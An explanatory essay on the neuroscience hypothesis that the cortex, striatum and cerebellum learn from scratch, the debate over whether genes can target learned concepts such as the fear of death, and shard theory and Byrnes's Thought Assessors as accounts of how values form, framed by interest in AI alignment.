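# The cortical learning-from-scratch hypothesis and arguments about value formation

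## What the hypothesis says and how it differs from a blank slate

The learning-from-scratch hypothesis holds that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up roughly nine tenths of the human brain by volume, begin life with more or less random fine wiring and do nothing useful for the animal until they have learned to. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth. Steven Byrnes set out the hypothesis for AI safety readers in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022). He thinks engineers may one day build an AI that learns as a brain does, and he wants to know how to give it the goals they intend. Humans already learn this way, so it matters what their genes put in place beforehand. Shard theory, an account of how human values form that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in the same year, takes a version of the hypothesis as its first assumption.

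### The parts of the brain

Brains process information through neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses to one another. A pulse influences the next neuron at a synapse, a junction that can be strong or weak. An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses. Most neuroscientists think the brain learns mainly by strengthening, weakening, adding and removing synapses.

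Anatomists divide the brain by position, cell type and embryonic origin. The table lists the parts relevant to the hypothesis, what each is usually thought to do, and how Byrnes classifies it.

| Part | What it is thought to do | Byrnes's view |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex in the broad sense, or pallium: the six-layered neocortex, the hippocampus, part of the amygdala | Perception, memory, language, planning, voluntary movement | Learns from scratch |
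| Extended striatum: caudate, putamen, nucleus accumbens, lateral septum, part of the amygdala | Choice among actions, learning from reward | Learns from scratch |
| Cerebellum | Coordination of movement, with some part in language, thought and emotion | Learns from scratch |
| Hypothalamus | Hunger, thirst, body temperature, sex, aggression, parenting | Innately specified |
| Brainstem | Breathing, heartbeat, reflexes, turning the eyes and head towards sudden events | Innately specified |
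| Thalamus | Relay of signals to and from the cortex | Mixed |
| Pallidum | Passing on the output of the striatum, among other things | Partly innate, partly undecided |

Byrnes calls the first three the Learning Subsystem. His Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay on his work, describes the Learning Subsystem as building a model of the world, generating plans and predicting how well they will turn out.

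### Random initialization

The idea of a random start comes from machine learning. A network that sorts photographs into ten equally common kinds, such as cats, cars and ships, takes the brightness of each pixel as input. At every step, the program multiplies numbers by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results, until it has a score for each kind. The kind with the highest score is the network's answer. Before training, the computer sets every weight at random, so the scores are meaningless and the network is right about one time in ten, the same as guessing. Training compares each answer with the correct one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of photographs, the network answers well.

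A network with random weights can still have a lot of structure. In a convolutional network, for years the standard design for images, each unit in the first layer receives input only from a small patch of pixels, and the network applies the same weights to every patch. Programmers chose this arrangement because an object looks much the same wherever it is in the picture. The design lets the network learn from fewer photographs than a network in which every unit connects to every pixel, though it does not help the untrained network tell a cat from a ship. Researchers call such a built-in leaning towards some kinds of pattern an inductive bias.

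### The claim and its boundaries

Byrnes proposes that the cortex, extended striatum and cerebellum start out like an untrained network, or in an equivalent state. By his definition, a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more than random outputs would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. He offers the hippocampus, which helps store memories of events, as an example for readers who know brains better than software. The ability to recall events is valuable, but a newborn has almost none to recall. In his view, the whole Learning Subsystem is made up of different kinds of memory, some very elaborate, and all of them start empty.

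Before the hypothesis had its present name, Byrnes described the neocortex in *My computational framework for the brain* (2020) as a memory system that is useless to the organism until it gradually accumulates information. He also called its algorithm "blank-slate", but by 2022 he was warning readers against that phrase.

Byrnes has also moved the anatomical boundary. The cortex and striatum together make up about 80% of the human brain's volume, and the cerebellum about 10%. Byrnes first put the share that learns from scratch at 96%, because he included the thalamus and the entire telencephalon (the part of the embryonic forebrain that yields the cortex, the striatum and the pallidum). In July 2024 he removed the pallidum and the thalamus. He had come to see parts of the pallidum as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system, and the thalamus has functions besides its part in the cortex's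 learning. He lowered the figure to "more than 90%" and kept it there in his January 2026 revision. He still expects minor exceptions. The olfactory bulb, for example, grows from the same embryonic tissue as the cortex but may function more like the thalamus.

### What "locally" concedes

Shard theory's version is "The cortex is basically (locally) randomly initialized," which Geoffrey Miller (2022) quotes and rejects in *The heritability of human values*. This version concerns how a region is wired, whereas Byrnes's definition concerns what the region does for the animal. The two mostly agree, since random wiring gives useless output. But a regularly wired region might also be useless before it learned anything, and it would then satisfy Byrnes's definition but not shard theory's.

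The word "locally" narrows the claim considerably. Byrnes and the shard theorists mean that, within a cluster of a few dozen neighbouring cells, it is random which cell connects to which incoming fibre. The connections between brain areas are far from random, and neither Byrnes nor the shard theorists think otherwise. Signals from the eyes, for example, reach the same region at the back of the head in every healthy infant.

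Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that genetic studies find heritable differences in structure all over the cortex. Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that is statistically associated with genetic differences. In the discussion under Miller's essay, Byrnes answered that the cortex's large-scale wiring is mostly or entirely innate, as are the differences in cell layers between areas. An untrained convolutional network has large-scale structure too. Genes can therefore prepare a patch of cortex to pick up certain kinds of pattern, but the patch still has to learn them.

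This answer is consistent with what Byrnes had written before. It means that evidence about the brain's gross anatomy can no longer do much to support or undermine the hypothesis. To test it, researchers have to examine connections between single cells or find out what a region does before it has learned anything.

### What genes may still supply

Byrnes lists four kinds of innate content that a cortex could have and still learn from scratch:

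- learning rules, which determine how synapses change in response to what neurons do;
- inference rules, which determine what signals a region sends out now, given what it has learned so far;
- architecture, the large-scale plan of connections within the cortex and to the rest of the brain;
- settings that programmers call hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which governs how much a single experience changes the synapses.

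The learning algorithm's settings may differ between areas of the cortex and change with age. A sensitive period, such as the years when a child can learn a language without a foreign accent, would be a time when some area of the cortex learns unusually fast. Chemical signals like acetylcholine may also change the settings from moment to moment. Byrnes writes that fifty thousand different learning algorithms in fifty thousand places would still count as learning from scratch, although he believes in cortical uniformity, the view that all parts of the cortex run much the same algorithm.

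The largest innate contribution lies outside the cortex, in the Steering Subsystem. This subsystem contains the reward function, the rule that determines which events are rewarding or punishing and so drive learning. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes traces all human desires directly or indirectly to the reward function, including compassion and the wish for justice. He compares a brain without a reward function to the game-playing program MuZero, which would keep making random moves forever if its reward were always zero.

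*Rethinking Innateness* (1996), by Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates and four colleagues, distinguishes three things that could be innate in the mind: representations, architecture and timing. An innate representation would be a particular pattern of synaptic strengths, present before experience, that encodes knowledge such as a rule of grammar. In an artificial network, it would correspond to weights that the programmer sets by hand. Architecture covers the types of neuron and how they respond, the number of layers, the density of cells, and the pathways between regions. Timing is the schedule of development, including when cells divide, when synapses sprout and die back, and when each sense begins to deliver signals. Elman and colleagues thought innate representations were rare in the cortex, and argued that architecture and timing could explain most of what others attributed to innate representations.

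In these terms, Byrnes denies that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum have innate representations, but allows them any amount of innate architecture and timing. He places many innate representations in the brainstem and hypothalamus. The word "locally" matters because a wiring plan detailed enough to set every connection and its strength would itself be an innate representation. A defender of learning from scratch therefore has to say how much detail the plan specifies.

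### Blank slates and innate modules

The blank slate is an image from empiricist philosophy, above all from John Locke, who compared the mind to white paper that experience fills with writing. Few people defend it literally, because a mind with no innate structure could not learn. More recently, critics have applied the label to theories that grant a general ability to learn and little else. Steven Pinker, in *The Slate's Last Stand*, a chapter of his book *The Blank Slate* (2002), finds even the best of these theories "barely coherent". He argues that a brain exists to accomplish certain goals and that its surroundings do not determine those goals. The same environment can accommodate animals that build dams, migrate by the stars or scent-mark trees.

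That is a good argument against the idea that the brain is only learning machinery, but it doesn't apply to Byrnes, whose learner has an innate reward function and brainstem reflexes. His disagreement with Pinker is narrower, and the work of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, shows it more clearly. They hold that the mind contains many specialized mechanisms, each with its own content, which natural selection shaped for problems that human ancestors met repeatedly. Their best-known example is a mechanism for detecting cheats in an exchange. Byrnes could accept that people everywhere become good at spotting cheats, but not that a cortical circuit can spot them before it has learned how. On his view, either the circuit learned the skill, perhaps because innate rewards made it worth learning, or the hypothalamus and brainstem detect the cheats.

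### Nature, nurture and the learned song

Byrnes gives two reasons for not classing the hypothesis as "nurture". The first is that the Steering Subsystem has to produce every useful behavior that learning has not shaped. He finds this plausible because the brainstem duplicates much of what the cortex can do, with its own circuits for vision and movement. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another that makes the animal run.

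The second reason is that an animal can learn from something other than its surroundings. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can assess how good a song sounds but has no instructions for singing one. The bird starts with noise, varies it and keeps whatever scores well, until it sings the song of its species. It has learned the whole skill by trial and error, yet any other bird with the same brainstem would end up with much the same song without copying anyone, so a biologist would be right to call the song innate. The example is hypothetical, but it was inspired by research showing that some dopamine neurons in songbirds send the song system signals that look like rewards for singing well. If brains work this way, a trait can be universal in a species, or run in families, and still reach the cortex through learning.

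### A tally of fights

The word "plasticity" can also cause confusion. Neuroscientists use it for any lasting change in the brain caused by particular conditions, and such changes also happen in the Steering Subsystem. In the mouse hypothalamus, a certain connection grows stronger when the animal wins a fight, and a mouse that has won many fights becomes more aggressive. The connection works as a tally, with roughly one adjustable quantity whose effect the mouse's genes determine in advance.

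Byrnes calls such a tally an idiosyncratic mutable variable, and gives other examples. A circuit in the rat's hypothalamus raises the animal's standing appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. The superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that directs gaze, keeps its maps of what the animal sees and hears aligned, even in animals that wear prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that eight adjustable numbers might be enough to maintain this alignment.

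A system that learns from scratch may have hundreds, thousands or millions of adjustable strengths, and it would probably perform better after training if it were larger, whereas it makes no sense to enlarge a tally. Byrnes accepts that there could in principle be cases in between, but every real case he has come across falls clearly on one side. The distinction rules out a poor argument on each side of the debate, because plasticity in the hypothalamus or the cortex does not show that the region learns from scratch.

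### Who agrees

Neuroscientists seldom frame the question as Byrnes does, and he has had trouble finding out what they think. When he asked a veteran of the field for an up-to-date reference on the evidence, the veteran gave him the title of a 25-year-old book. The veteran said that researchers had enjoyed debating nature and nurture in the 1990s and then grew sick of it. Byrnes wrote a new survey of opinion for the January 2026 revision, and he describes the survey as caricatured.

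Byrnes counts connectionist computational neuroscientists, who explain thought by networks of simple units, among his allies. One of them, Randall O'Reilly, has endorsed in an interview the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes also expects agreement from Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who contrast an old brain with a new one. He notes that many computer models of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch in practice, whatever their builders say about innateness. The closest match he has found in print is the 2017 book *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, in which Ellis and Solms argue on developmental and genetic grounds that the neocortex can contain no innate cognitive modules. They divide the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains along a boundary much like his.

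Byrnes places Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby on the other side, along with Joshua Tenenbaum and other cognitive scientists who model thinking as inference in probabilistic programs. He also counts people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" as opponents. A pretrained network starts with weights from earlier training and can do something useful at once, and on this view evolution has given the cortex a similar start. A further group discusses learning and innateness for the brain as a whole. Byrnes's examples are two 2019 papers, one by Blake Richards and 31 coauthors and one by Tony Zador, neither of which mentions that the cortex and the brainstem might differ radically in this respect.

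Many of these placements are Byrnes's guesses about what people would say if asked, so the survey is weak evidence of what they actually think. Some related views also don't fit on his line. In *Sinking In*, Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020) argue that genetic evolution has shaped the periphery of human cognition but not its central processes. They think people learn some fears more readily than others because of what catches their attention, not because the learning mechanism is special. Byrnes could agree with much of this, but his boundary is between brain regions and theirs is between peripheral and central processes, so evidence might well support one and not the other.

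### When does a brain begin?

A computer draws an artificial network's initial weights before training starts, but a brain has no single moment at which it is initialized. According to Dowling's *The Great Brain Debate* (2004), about three weeks after conception some 125,000 cells form a flat sheet from which the brain will grow. At times during gestation the embryo may generate more than 500,000 cells a minute, and many regions produce surplus neurons that later die. BrainFacts explains that new neurons also have to travel from the inner surface of the embryonic brain to their final positions. Neurons become active early, too. UC Santa Cruz (2025) reported that organoids, small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, fire in structured sequences without ever having received sensory input.

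A commenter on Byrnes's essay asked when a brain is initialized. Candidates include the formation of the neural tube, the first synapses, the end of the major pruning of surplus synapses, birth, and the day when all the senses have begun to transmit. Initialization and refinement happen at the same time, so which of the two a given change belongs to is a matter of taste. Learning also partly constructs the brain, since activity adds and removes connections as well as adjusting them.

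Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which engineers someday write software that performs the same useful computations as the neocortex, for the same reasons. If that software might look like an algorithm that learns from scratch, then the hypothesis holds in the sense that matters to him, whatever the order of events in the embryo. The commenter agreed that such a program could end up in a state very similar to an adult brain's, but still doubted that real brains keep all their genetic information in the learning rule and the architecture and none in the starting strengths.

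The reply is more useful to an engineer than to an anatomist, who still needs to know what to look for and when. It also leaves a loophole that the commenter had noticed. A learning rule could begin by setting every synapse to its adult value. Such a brain would start out useless and become useful, formally through a learning rule, even though the genes had supplied all the content. To exclude this case, "learning" has to mean that the brain takes information from the signals passing through it. The most workable line is therefore between wiring that forms under chemical guidance even while neurons are silent, which belongs to the starting state, and wiring that depends on neural activity. Different regions, and different synapses within a region, may cross that line at different times.

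Byrnes accepts that some of this learning happens before birth. He calls his phrase "useless at birth" an oversimplification because a fetus can already learn from sounds, bodily sensations and its own movements, and perhaps from spontaneous activity in the retina, which could stand in for real images.

### What would count against it

The hypothesis allows for learning before birth, so a newborn's abilities do not refute it. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a virtual world. For some of the chicks, objects that went behind one screen could reappear behind another. Those chicks still stayed near the screen where the object had disappeared. In *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (2024), Byrnes accepted the result and gave three possible explanations, all compatible with his hypothesis. The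 chicks' learning algorithms might have a strong inductive bias towards lasting objects, or spontaneous activity in the retina might have trained them inside the egg. He suspected the third explanation, that a brainstem circuit keeps track of where the chick last saw something worth approaching.

A real counterexample to the hypothesis must be a behaviour that is useful to the animal, that the cortex, striatum or cerebellum generates, and that the animal could not have learned from any earlier signal, whether from outside its body or inside it.

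Smell provides the closest thing so far to a counterexample. A baby mouse runs from the odour of a fox even if it has never encountered one, and a laboratory mouse could not have learned about foxes in the womb. Spontaneous activity is unlikely to explain the reaction, because it would have to carry the information that this particular odour means danger. The Simons Foundation's *Surprising Codes for Innate Behavior* links such innate reactions to one part of the amygdala, the posterolateral cortical amygdala, and learned reactions to the piriform cortex. Inputs from the olfactory bulb spread across the piriform cortex, as one would expect of a region with random local wiring, but they reach the cortical amygdala in a different pattern. *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, by Howe, Chan and colleagues, also starts from the finding that this area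 mediates innate attraction and aversion to odours. The cortical amygdala is part of the cortex in the broad sense, so taken at face value, the finding contradicts the claim that the whole cortex learns from scratch.

Byrnes ran into a related problem in *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* (2023). In his view, the signals behind an innate reaction to a smell should travel from the nose to the hypothalamus or brainstem without passing through any region that learns from scratch, but he could not find the route. He gave 50% odds that a direct connection from the olfactory bulb exists, as a 2018 paper had reported, and later found a second paper with a similar claim. He also gave 60% odds that on closer study he would move the medial amygdala, another part of the amygdala, into the Steering Subsystem. Another possibility was that this region might start as a simple relay, which passes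 each input on to a matching output, and begin to learn afterwards. The region would then still be a learning system, but it would not meet the definition of learning from scratch, because such a relay sends useful signals from the first day.

Moving one small nucleus across the boundary is the kind of minor exception Byrnes said he expected. But if he moved every region in which someone found an innate function, the hypothesis would become true by definition. Drawing the boundary around whole structures with a common embryonic origin somewhat limits his ability to do this. An unlearned response in a small part of the amygdala would be a minor problem for the hypothesis, but one in the neocortex could be serious. Suppose experimenters kept an animal's visual system silent from before birth, with no retinal waves and no light, and its visual cortex, on first use, detected a predator and triggered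 an escape. Byrnes could not reconcile the hypothesis with that result by making small changes to the boundary.

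## The argument that genes cannot point at learned concepts

If people learn their concepts, it is hard to see how genes could make them care about anything that only those concepts can pick out. Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, developed this difficulty into an argument that became part of the basis of shard theory. He starts with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a world model, a store of concepts and expectations that it uses to predict what happens next, and this model will include a concept of a tree. Before training, the engineer doesn't know which parts of the network will encode that concept, or how, so she can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. Turner thinks human genes face the same obstacle in the brain.

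### The fear of death

Turner's main example is the fear of death. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn the concept of death during their lives, as part of a world model that is probably in the cortex.
2. The cortex probably starts with random fine wiring, so different neurons come to encode the concept in different people.
3. Genes can wire a circuit to a concept only if the neurons that encode it are in a predictable place, which Turner calls a neural address.
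4. Therefore, genes cannot build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent otherwise. If people fear death, the fear must arise in some other way.

Turner presents this as an inference, not a proof. As evidence that locations vary, he notes that even the broad area that handles language differs from person to person. He also accepts that genes influence the fear of death indirectly, since they help to produce the whole adult brain. Similarly, a programmer helps to produce a trained network by choosing the training method and the data, but still can't tell when the network is processing a tree.

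### What genes can and cannot reach

Genes can make use of signals that arrive at fixed locations. For example, the cells that carry signals out of the retina are in a predictable place, so genes could connect them to a circuit that detects cute faces and triggers reward. Genes can also set the brain's learning architecture, its broad reward systems and the learning rates of its regions. Quintin Pope, Turner's collaborator on shard theory, adds that genes can attach rewards to the sensations that accompany sex.

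Turner thinks genes cannot specify circuits that detect whether a person is:

- thinking about cheating on a partner, about family or about seeking power;
- judging someone else to have higher status;
- dealing with a swindler, whom the circuit would then make the person want to punish;
- facing a sunk cost, that is, money or effort already spent beyond recovery;
- considering a real situation or a fictional one;
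- revising basic concepts, for example on learning that animals consist of cells.

People who love dogs still love them after a biology lesson changes how they think about dogs, and Turner doubts that any innate procedure transfers the affection to the new way of thinking. He used to assume that genes acted on such values directly, perhaps by detecting a thought about helping a friend and rewarding it. After he gave up that assumption, he could not explain why almost everyone cares about other people.

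### Three possibilities and their odds

Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

- Genes can locate learned concepts, and engineers could do the same in an AI.
- Genes can locate learned concepts, but only by a method that engineers cannot copy.
- Genes cannot refer directly to the vast majority of the interesting things that people think about.

He argues for the last of these, and believes that either it or the first would be enormous news for AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. If genes can find concepts, engineers have a method to look for. If genes can't, people come to care about one another without such a method, and engineers might manage without it too.

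Turner first put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at less than 4%. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, he gave an 8% chance that genes have access to "several interesting mental events". He lowered this to 3% on 29 August 2022, partly because of a 1950s dispute about instinct. Konrad Lorenz had attributed the pecking of newly hatched chicks to innate forces, and Daniel Lehrman countered with research by Kuo, who had traced the pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Kuo's finding is a good reason to be cautious about the word "innate", but pecking requires no abstract concept, so the finding is weak evidence about whether genes can access one. In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30%, because a new way of training artificial networks had made him less sure that genes have no control over where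 learning takes place.

### Identifying a concept by what activates it

One commenter on Turner's essay objected that an address isn't the only way to identify something. Suppose genes encoded rough descriptions of a few trees. Once the brain had matured, some process could activate the descriptions and find the neuron that responded most strongly to them, wherever it was. The commenter didn't believe this happens with trees but thought something similar could work for death, which could be described as following serious illness and pain, resembling dreamless sleep and ending a person's influence on the world. The description would only have to fit the concept of death better than it fitted other concepts, so it would work equally well in people who believe in ghosts and people who don't.

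Turner answered that many of these clues are also abstract concepts, so they pose the same problem. He accepted that such a scheme was possible in principle, but compared it to AI alignment proposals that nobody can immediately refute and that fail when tried. Another participant pointed out that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and that it isn't a long sleep. If an innate circuit were waiting for the concept, children should fear death as soon as they understood it. Adults can also work out that death is bad from everything else they want. They would hate to have an arm turn into a balloon animal, though evolution did not prepare them for that. The first commenter conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears, but still thought that genes might anchor some of those.

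The objection shows that the third premise is too strong, because a description can pick out a neuron without giving its address. But the commenter did not say how a brain would store the description or carry out the search.

Imprinting may be a simple case of such a mechanism. According to another commenter, a chick hatches with a circuit that responds to something large and moving that stays nearby, which is almost always a parent. While the circuit keeps the chick close, the learning parts of its brain form a detailed representation of that parent, which gradually takes over from the circuit. The circuit can also respond to the wrong thing, so some chicks imprint on a human or a glider. The commenter called this mechanism proxy matching and suggested that it also explains jealousy, for which the innate cues might include gaze, smiles and touch. The commenter said less about the sense of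 justice, mainly observing that people get angry at inanimate objects, which looks like the same kind of error.

Turner replied that imprinting relies on sensory signals, which he had already said genes could access. He asked what innate cue there could be for a concept such as being cheated, and why it would attach so reliably to that concept. Neither side had an answer based on actual neural circuits.

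Some of the disagreement was about the word "directly". Ngo complained that what one person considers a roundabout method, another might consider direct specification. Another commenter proposed avoiding the word by looking for a gene whose only visible effect is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. Such a gene would demonstrate fine control over a learned concept, however long the chain of causes. Pope agreed that genes can make people more or less inclined to seek power, but he cared more about how they do it, since engineers might be able to copy the steps.

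### Concepts that learn to predict the body

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that genes never had to locate learned concepts in the cortex. Evolution produced circuits that regulated hunger, reproduction and responses to danger long before the cortex existed, and even organisms without neurons look for food and avoid threats. The older circuits act on the body, and the newer parts of the brain sense the results through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. In his view, the newer parts are prediction machines that learn to predict these bodily signals, among other things, so the concepts they form are tied to the older circuits from the start. As evidence, he notes that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off some of the body's fear response.

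Byrnes described a similar process in an earlier essay, *Inner alignment in the brain*. When something black scuttles into view, the midbrain (the upper part of the brainstem) makes the person flinch and speeds up their heart. The neocortex registers both the spider and the bodily reaction, and learns that spiders are scary. Later, just imagining a spider may make the person's heart race.

If this is right, genes need to locate only the fear signal, and learning connects it to the concept. Turner accepted that he should have discussed the point, but he asked for evidence that this mechanism gives genes access to abstract concepts, and he did not see how bodily signals made love of family easier to explain. Kulveit's example does not provide that evidence, because an adult could have come to fear armed strangers in several ways. Kulveit's mechanism also works only for concepts that help to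 predict some innate reaction. The concept of a spider clearly does, but it's hard to think of a bodily signal that would explain why people are reluctant to abandon a sunk cost.

Social concepts are a harder case. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone tells Dwarkesh Patel that he imagines misdescribing the ideas of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and feeling ashamed because LeCun might be listening. Evolution could not have prepared his brain for LeCun or for podcasts. But the brainstem and hypothalamus might contain crude innate cues for status and friendliness, and parts of the cortex or amygdala could learn to predict the reactions that these cues trigger. The neurons that make the prediction would then be the ones that matter for status, without anything having to locate them in advance. Marblestone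 describes the idea as very speculative and credits it to Byrnes, who calls such predictors Thought Assessors. It depends on whether the innate cues exist and are specific enough.

### Concepts in predictable places

Another commenter doubted that the locations of concepts are unpredictable. The feeling of something hot on the elbow arrives at a known place in the brain. If other concepts form at regular distances from one another, a few sensations with known locations would determine where the rest end up, and genes could then attach reward to the right spot.

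Turner had considered a version of this idea in his essay, in which everyone learns to detect edges first, then shapes, then people, and stores each of these in a similar position relative to the others. He rejected it because the cortex of people who are blind from birth develops very different functional areas. Their concept of a person should therefore be somewhere else, and a circuit that checked the usual spot would miss it. Since blind people still care about others, Turner concluded that the circuit either doesn't exist or isn't an important reason why people care. He called this decisive. The commenter disagreed, arguing that nobody knows how the brain's physical layout corresponds to the computations it performs, so the layout might change without affecting the concept of a person.

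Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that caring about one's standing with other people seemed to him to be built in, and that he knew of no good hypothesis about how evolution had done it. He considered the same proposal, that evolution might have hard-coded the coordinates of a place in the brain, but rejected it because children who lose half of the brain to surgery still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

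Both cases are strong evidence against a circuit that reads from one fixed spot, but weaker evidence against a coarser arrangement. Turner changed his mind about the coarser arrangement in 2024 because of gradient routing, a technique in which programmers decide which parts of an artificial network learn from which data. If genes could steer certain kinds of learning towards a certain region of cortex, an innate circuit could connect to the whole region without having to find individual neurons. Turner says it isn't clear that genes can do this. Still, one engineering result raised his estimate tenfold, which suggests that the earlier figures partly reflected how few workable mechanisms he could think of.

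### Miller's objection

Geoffrey Miller had already made that criticism. In *The heritability of human values*, he rejects the idea that genes would have to "scan" a brain for the concept of death. A genetic variant builds a slightly different animal, and if that animal does better than its rivals, the variant spreads. This process doesn't require genes to read anything off the finished brain. Miller argues that if it did, genes could not build a spine, a heart or a retina either. He later described the case against an innate fear of death as an argument from failure of imagination, since nobody fully understands how genes build a finger either.

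This mostly answers a claim that Turner doesn't make. He agrees that selection shaped people to be afraid when death seems likely and to care more about their own group. He asks what selection changed in the developing brain to produce these tendencies. A commenter on Miller's essay contrasted the fear of death with the blink reflex. Genes build much the same reflex circuit in every baby's brainstem before the baby has any use for it. Babies are not born with a fear of death in the abstract, so any genetic contribution has to work through a great deal of learning. Miller's comparison with organs fails for the same reason. The parts of a heart grow in the same arrangement in everyone, so genes can join them as they form, but nothing marks out the neurons for "death" until a person has learned the concept.

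Miller's more relevant point was that animals of many species reliably keep track of predators, mates and kin, which suggests to him that the details of brain development do not constrain evolution much. Turner replied that biologists might not notice the cases where evolution failed. He imagined frogs that know a certain undercurrent is deadly but cannot detect it with their senses. Selection might be unable to make the frogs fear it, and an observer impressed by all the dangers they do avoid would not notice that this fear was missing. Turner's reply is reasonable, but it makes his position hard to test. Miller's examples do little to settle the matter because most of them involve the senses, and Turner's position allows for sensory adaptations. One example is the jumping spider, whose extra eyes detect predators behind it.

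### Byrnes's narrower version

Byrnes told Miller that he would not have put the argument as Turner did. He thinks the concept of death centrally involves certain neurons in the temporal lobe. These may be in the same part of the lobe in most people, perhaps even to the millimetre, but he doubts that they are the same individual neurons. Some cultures might have two concepts of death, and young children have none. Genes therefore can't contain an instruction to connect, say, temporal-lobe neuron 89,642 to the hypothalamus. Byrnes doesn't believe that humans have an innate fear of death, but he allows that genes could produce one by a more indirect route that involves learning.

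In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an essay that Turner describes as related to his own, Byrnes treats the difficulty as a puzzle that evolution must have solved. He expects the innate circuits for social instincts to be in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and these circuits must somehow respond to concepts that the cortex has learned. For Byrnes, Turner's list of things that genes cannot access is partly a list of connections that still need an explanation.

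In a footnote, Turner remarks that learning from scratch is sufficient to put values out of the genes' reach, but not necessary. He is right that it isn't necessary, since a cortex might start with innate circuits for recognizing faces and still store "marriage" or "money" in neurons that no gene could predict. Whether it is sufficient depends on what "reach" means. Random initial wiring prevents genes from connecting a circuit to particular neurons in advance, but a concept could still become attached to an innate signal later, as Kulveit and Byrnes propose. Both of their accounts work in a cortex that starts out knowing nothing.

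## Two accounts of how values form in a brain that learns from scratch

If genes cannot connect a circuit to the concept of juice or friendship in advance, something that happens during life has to make those concepts matter to a person. According to shard theory, rewards strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to them, and a person's values are the influences on decisions that build up this way. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict its own innate reactions, and that a concept starts to matter when it sets off one of these predictions. Both accounts rely on two kinds of learning that are also common in AI.

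### Learning from reward and from prediction

In reinforcement learning, an animal or a program acts, receives a reward or a punishment, and becomes more likely to repeat what paid off. Most versions also learn how much reward to expect. Suppose a rat hears a tone and then gets a drop of sugar water worth 1 unit of reward. A method called temporal-difference (TD) learning calculates an error:

error = reward received + reward still expected − reward expected a moment earlier

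It then shifts the earlier expectation by a fraction of the error. On the first trial the rat expects nothing from the tone, so the error is 1. If the fraction is one tenth, the tone's value rises to 0.1. After a second trial it is 0.19, and after many trials it is almost 1. If a light regularly comes before the tone, the light gains value too. Neuroscientists first found dopamine signals that behave like this error in macaques, according to *Integrative neural mechanisms for social communication of learned vocal behavior* (2025), a review of research on birdsong.

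Prediction learning needs no reward. The system predicts its next sensory input and adjusts when the prediction is wrong. A cortex could build a detailed world model this way, but knowing that a cup is about to fall is different from wanting to catch it.

### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner explain shard theory with a baby who comes to like juice. The baby's genes supply a few reflexes and a reward for sugar on the tongue. At first the baby gets juice by reflex and luck. When it tastes the sugar, the reward strengthens whatever its brain was doing just before, including its response to the sight of a juice pouch. The baby is then more likely to reach for the next pouch it sees.

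Meanwhile, prediction learning is building a world model. The baby learns that a pouch still exists when it is out of view, and that turning round or crawling can bring it back. Whenever such a step leads to juice, the reward strengthens it. Eventually the child can work out where a pouch might be and plan how to get it. Pope and Turner call the learned influence behind this behavior a juice shard. It becomes active in situations like those that led to juice before, and makes the child more likely to choose plans that the world model predicts will end in juice. Other shards, perhaps one for staying near a parent, favor other plans, in a process that Pope and Turner compare to bidding.

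On this account, the child wants juice and not the reward signal. When the reward arrived, the active neurons in the cortex represented things like pouches and sweetness, so the reward could strengthen only those, because the baby had no concept of a reward signal. If the child learns about dopamine years later, it will judge the prospect of an electrode in its brain by the values it already has, such as its desires for juice and friends.

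Social values are harder to explain than a taste for sugar. Suppose a woman rereads a text message an hour after sending it, realizes that it was rude, and blushes. She is alone, so she can't see anyone frown or hear anyone's tone of voice. She recognizes the rudeness only because she understands the words, and the juice example doesn't show how an innate circuit could respond to that understanding. Past embarrassments may have taught her to react this way, but the earlier ones would also need an explanation.

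*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* accepts that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which animals learn to link events that occur together. But it objects that the theory ignores top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less tied to particular contexts. For example, someone who gives up meat after reading a book may lose the taste for bacon both at home and in restaurants, without having to unlearn it separately in each place.

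### Thought Assessors

Byrnes starts from innate reactions. In *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), he compares the Steering Subsystem to the part of a tax program that specifies which forms to attach in which state. The subsystem contains concrete rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, but none that refer to learned concepts like debt, popularity or soy sauce.

Thought Assessors, the learned predictors that Marblestone credited to Byrnes, connect such concepts to the rules. Each Assessor predicts one signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as the command for goosebumps, crying or running away. The process has four steps:

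1. The cortex produces a thought, which may be a perception, a memory or a plan.
2. The Assessor receives input from many cortical neurons and guesses whether its signal is about to occur.
3. The Steering Subsystem reacts, using both this guess and its own senses.
4. The actual reaction returns to the Assessor as the correct answer. Connections from neurons that helped the guess stay strong, and the others weaken.

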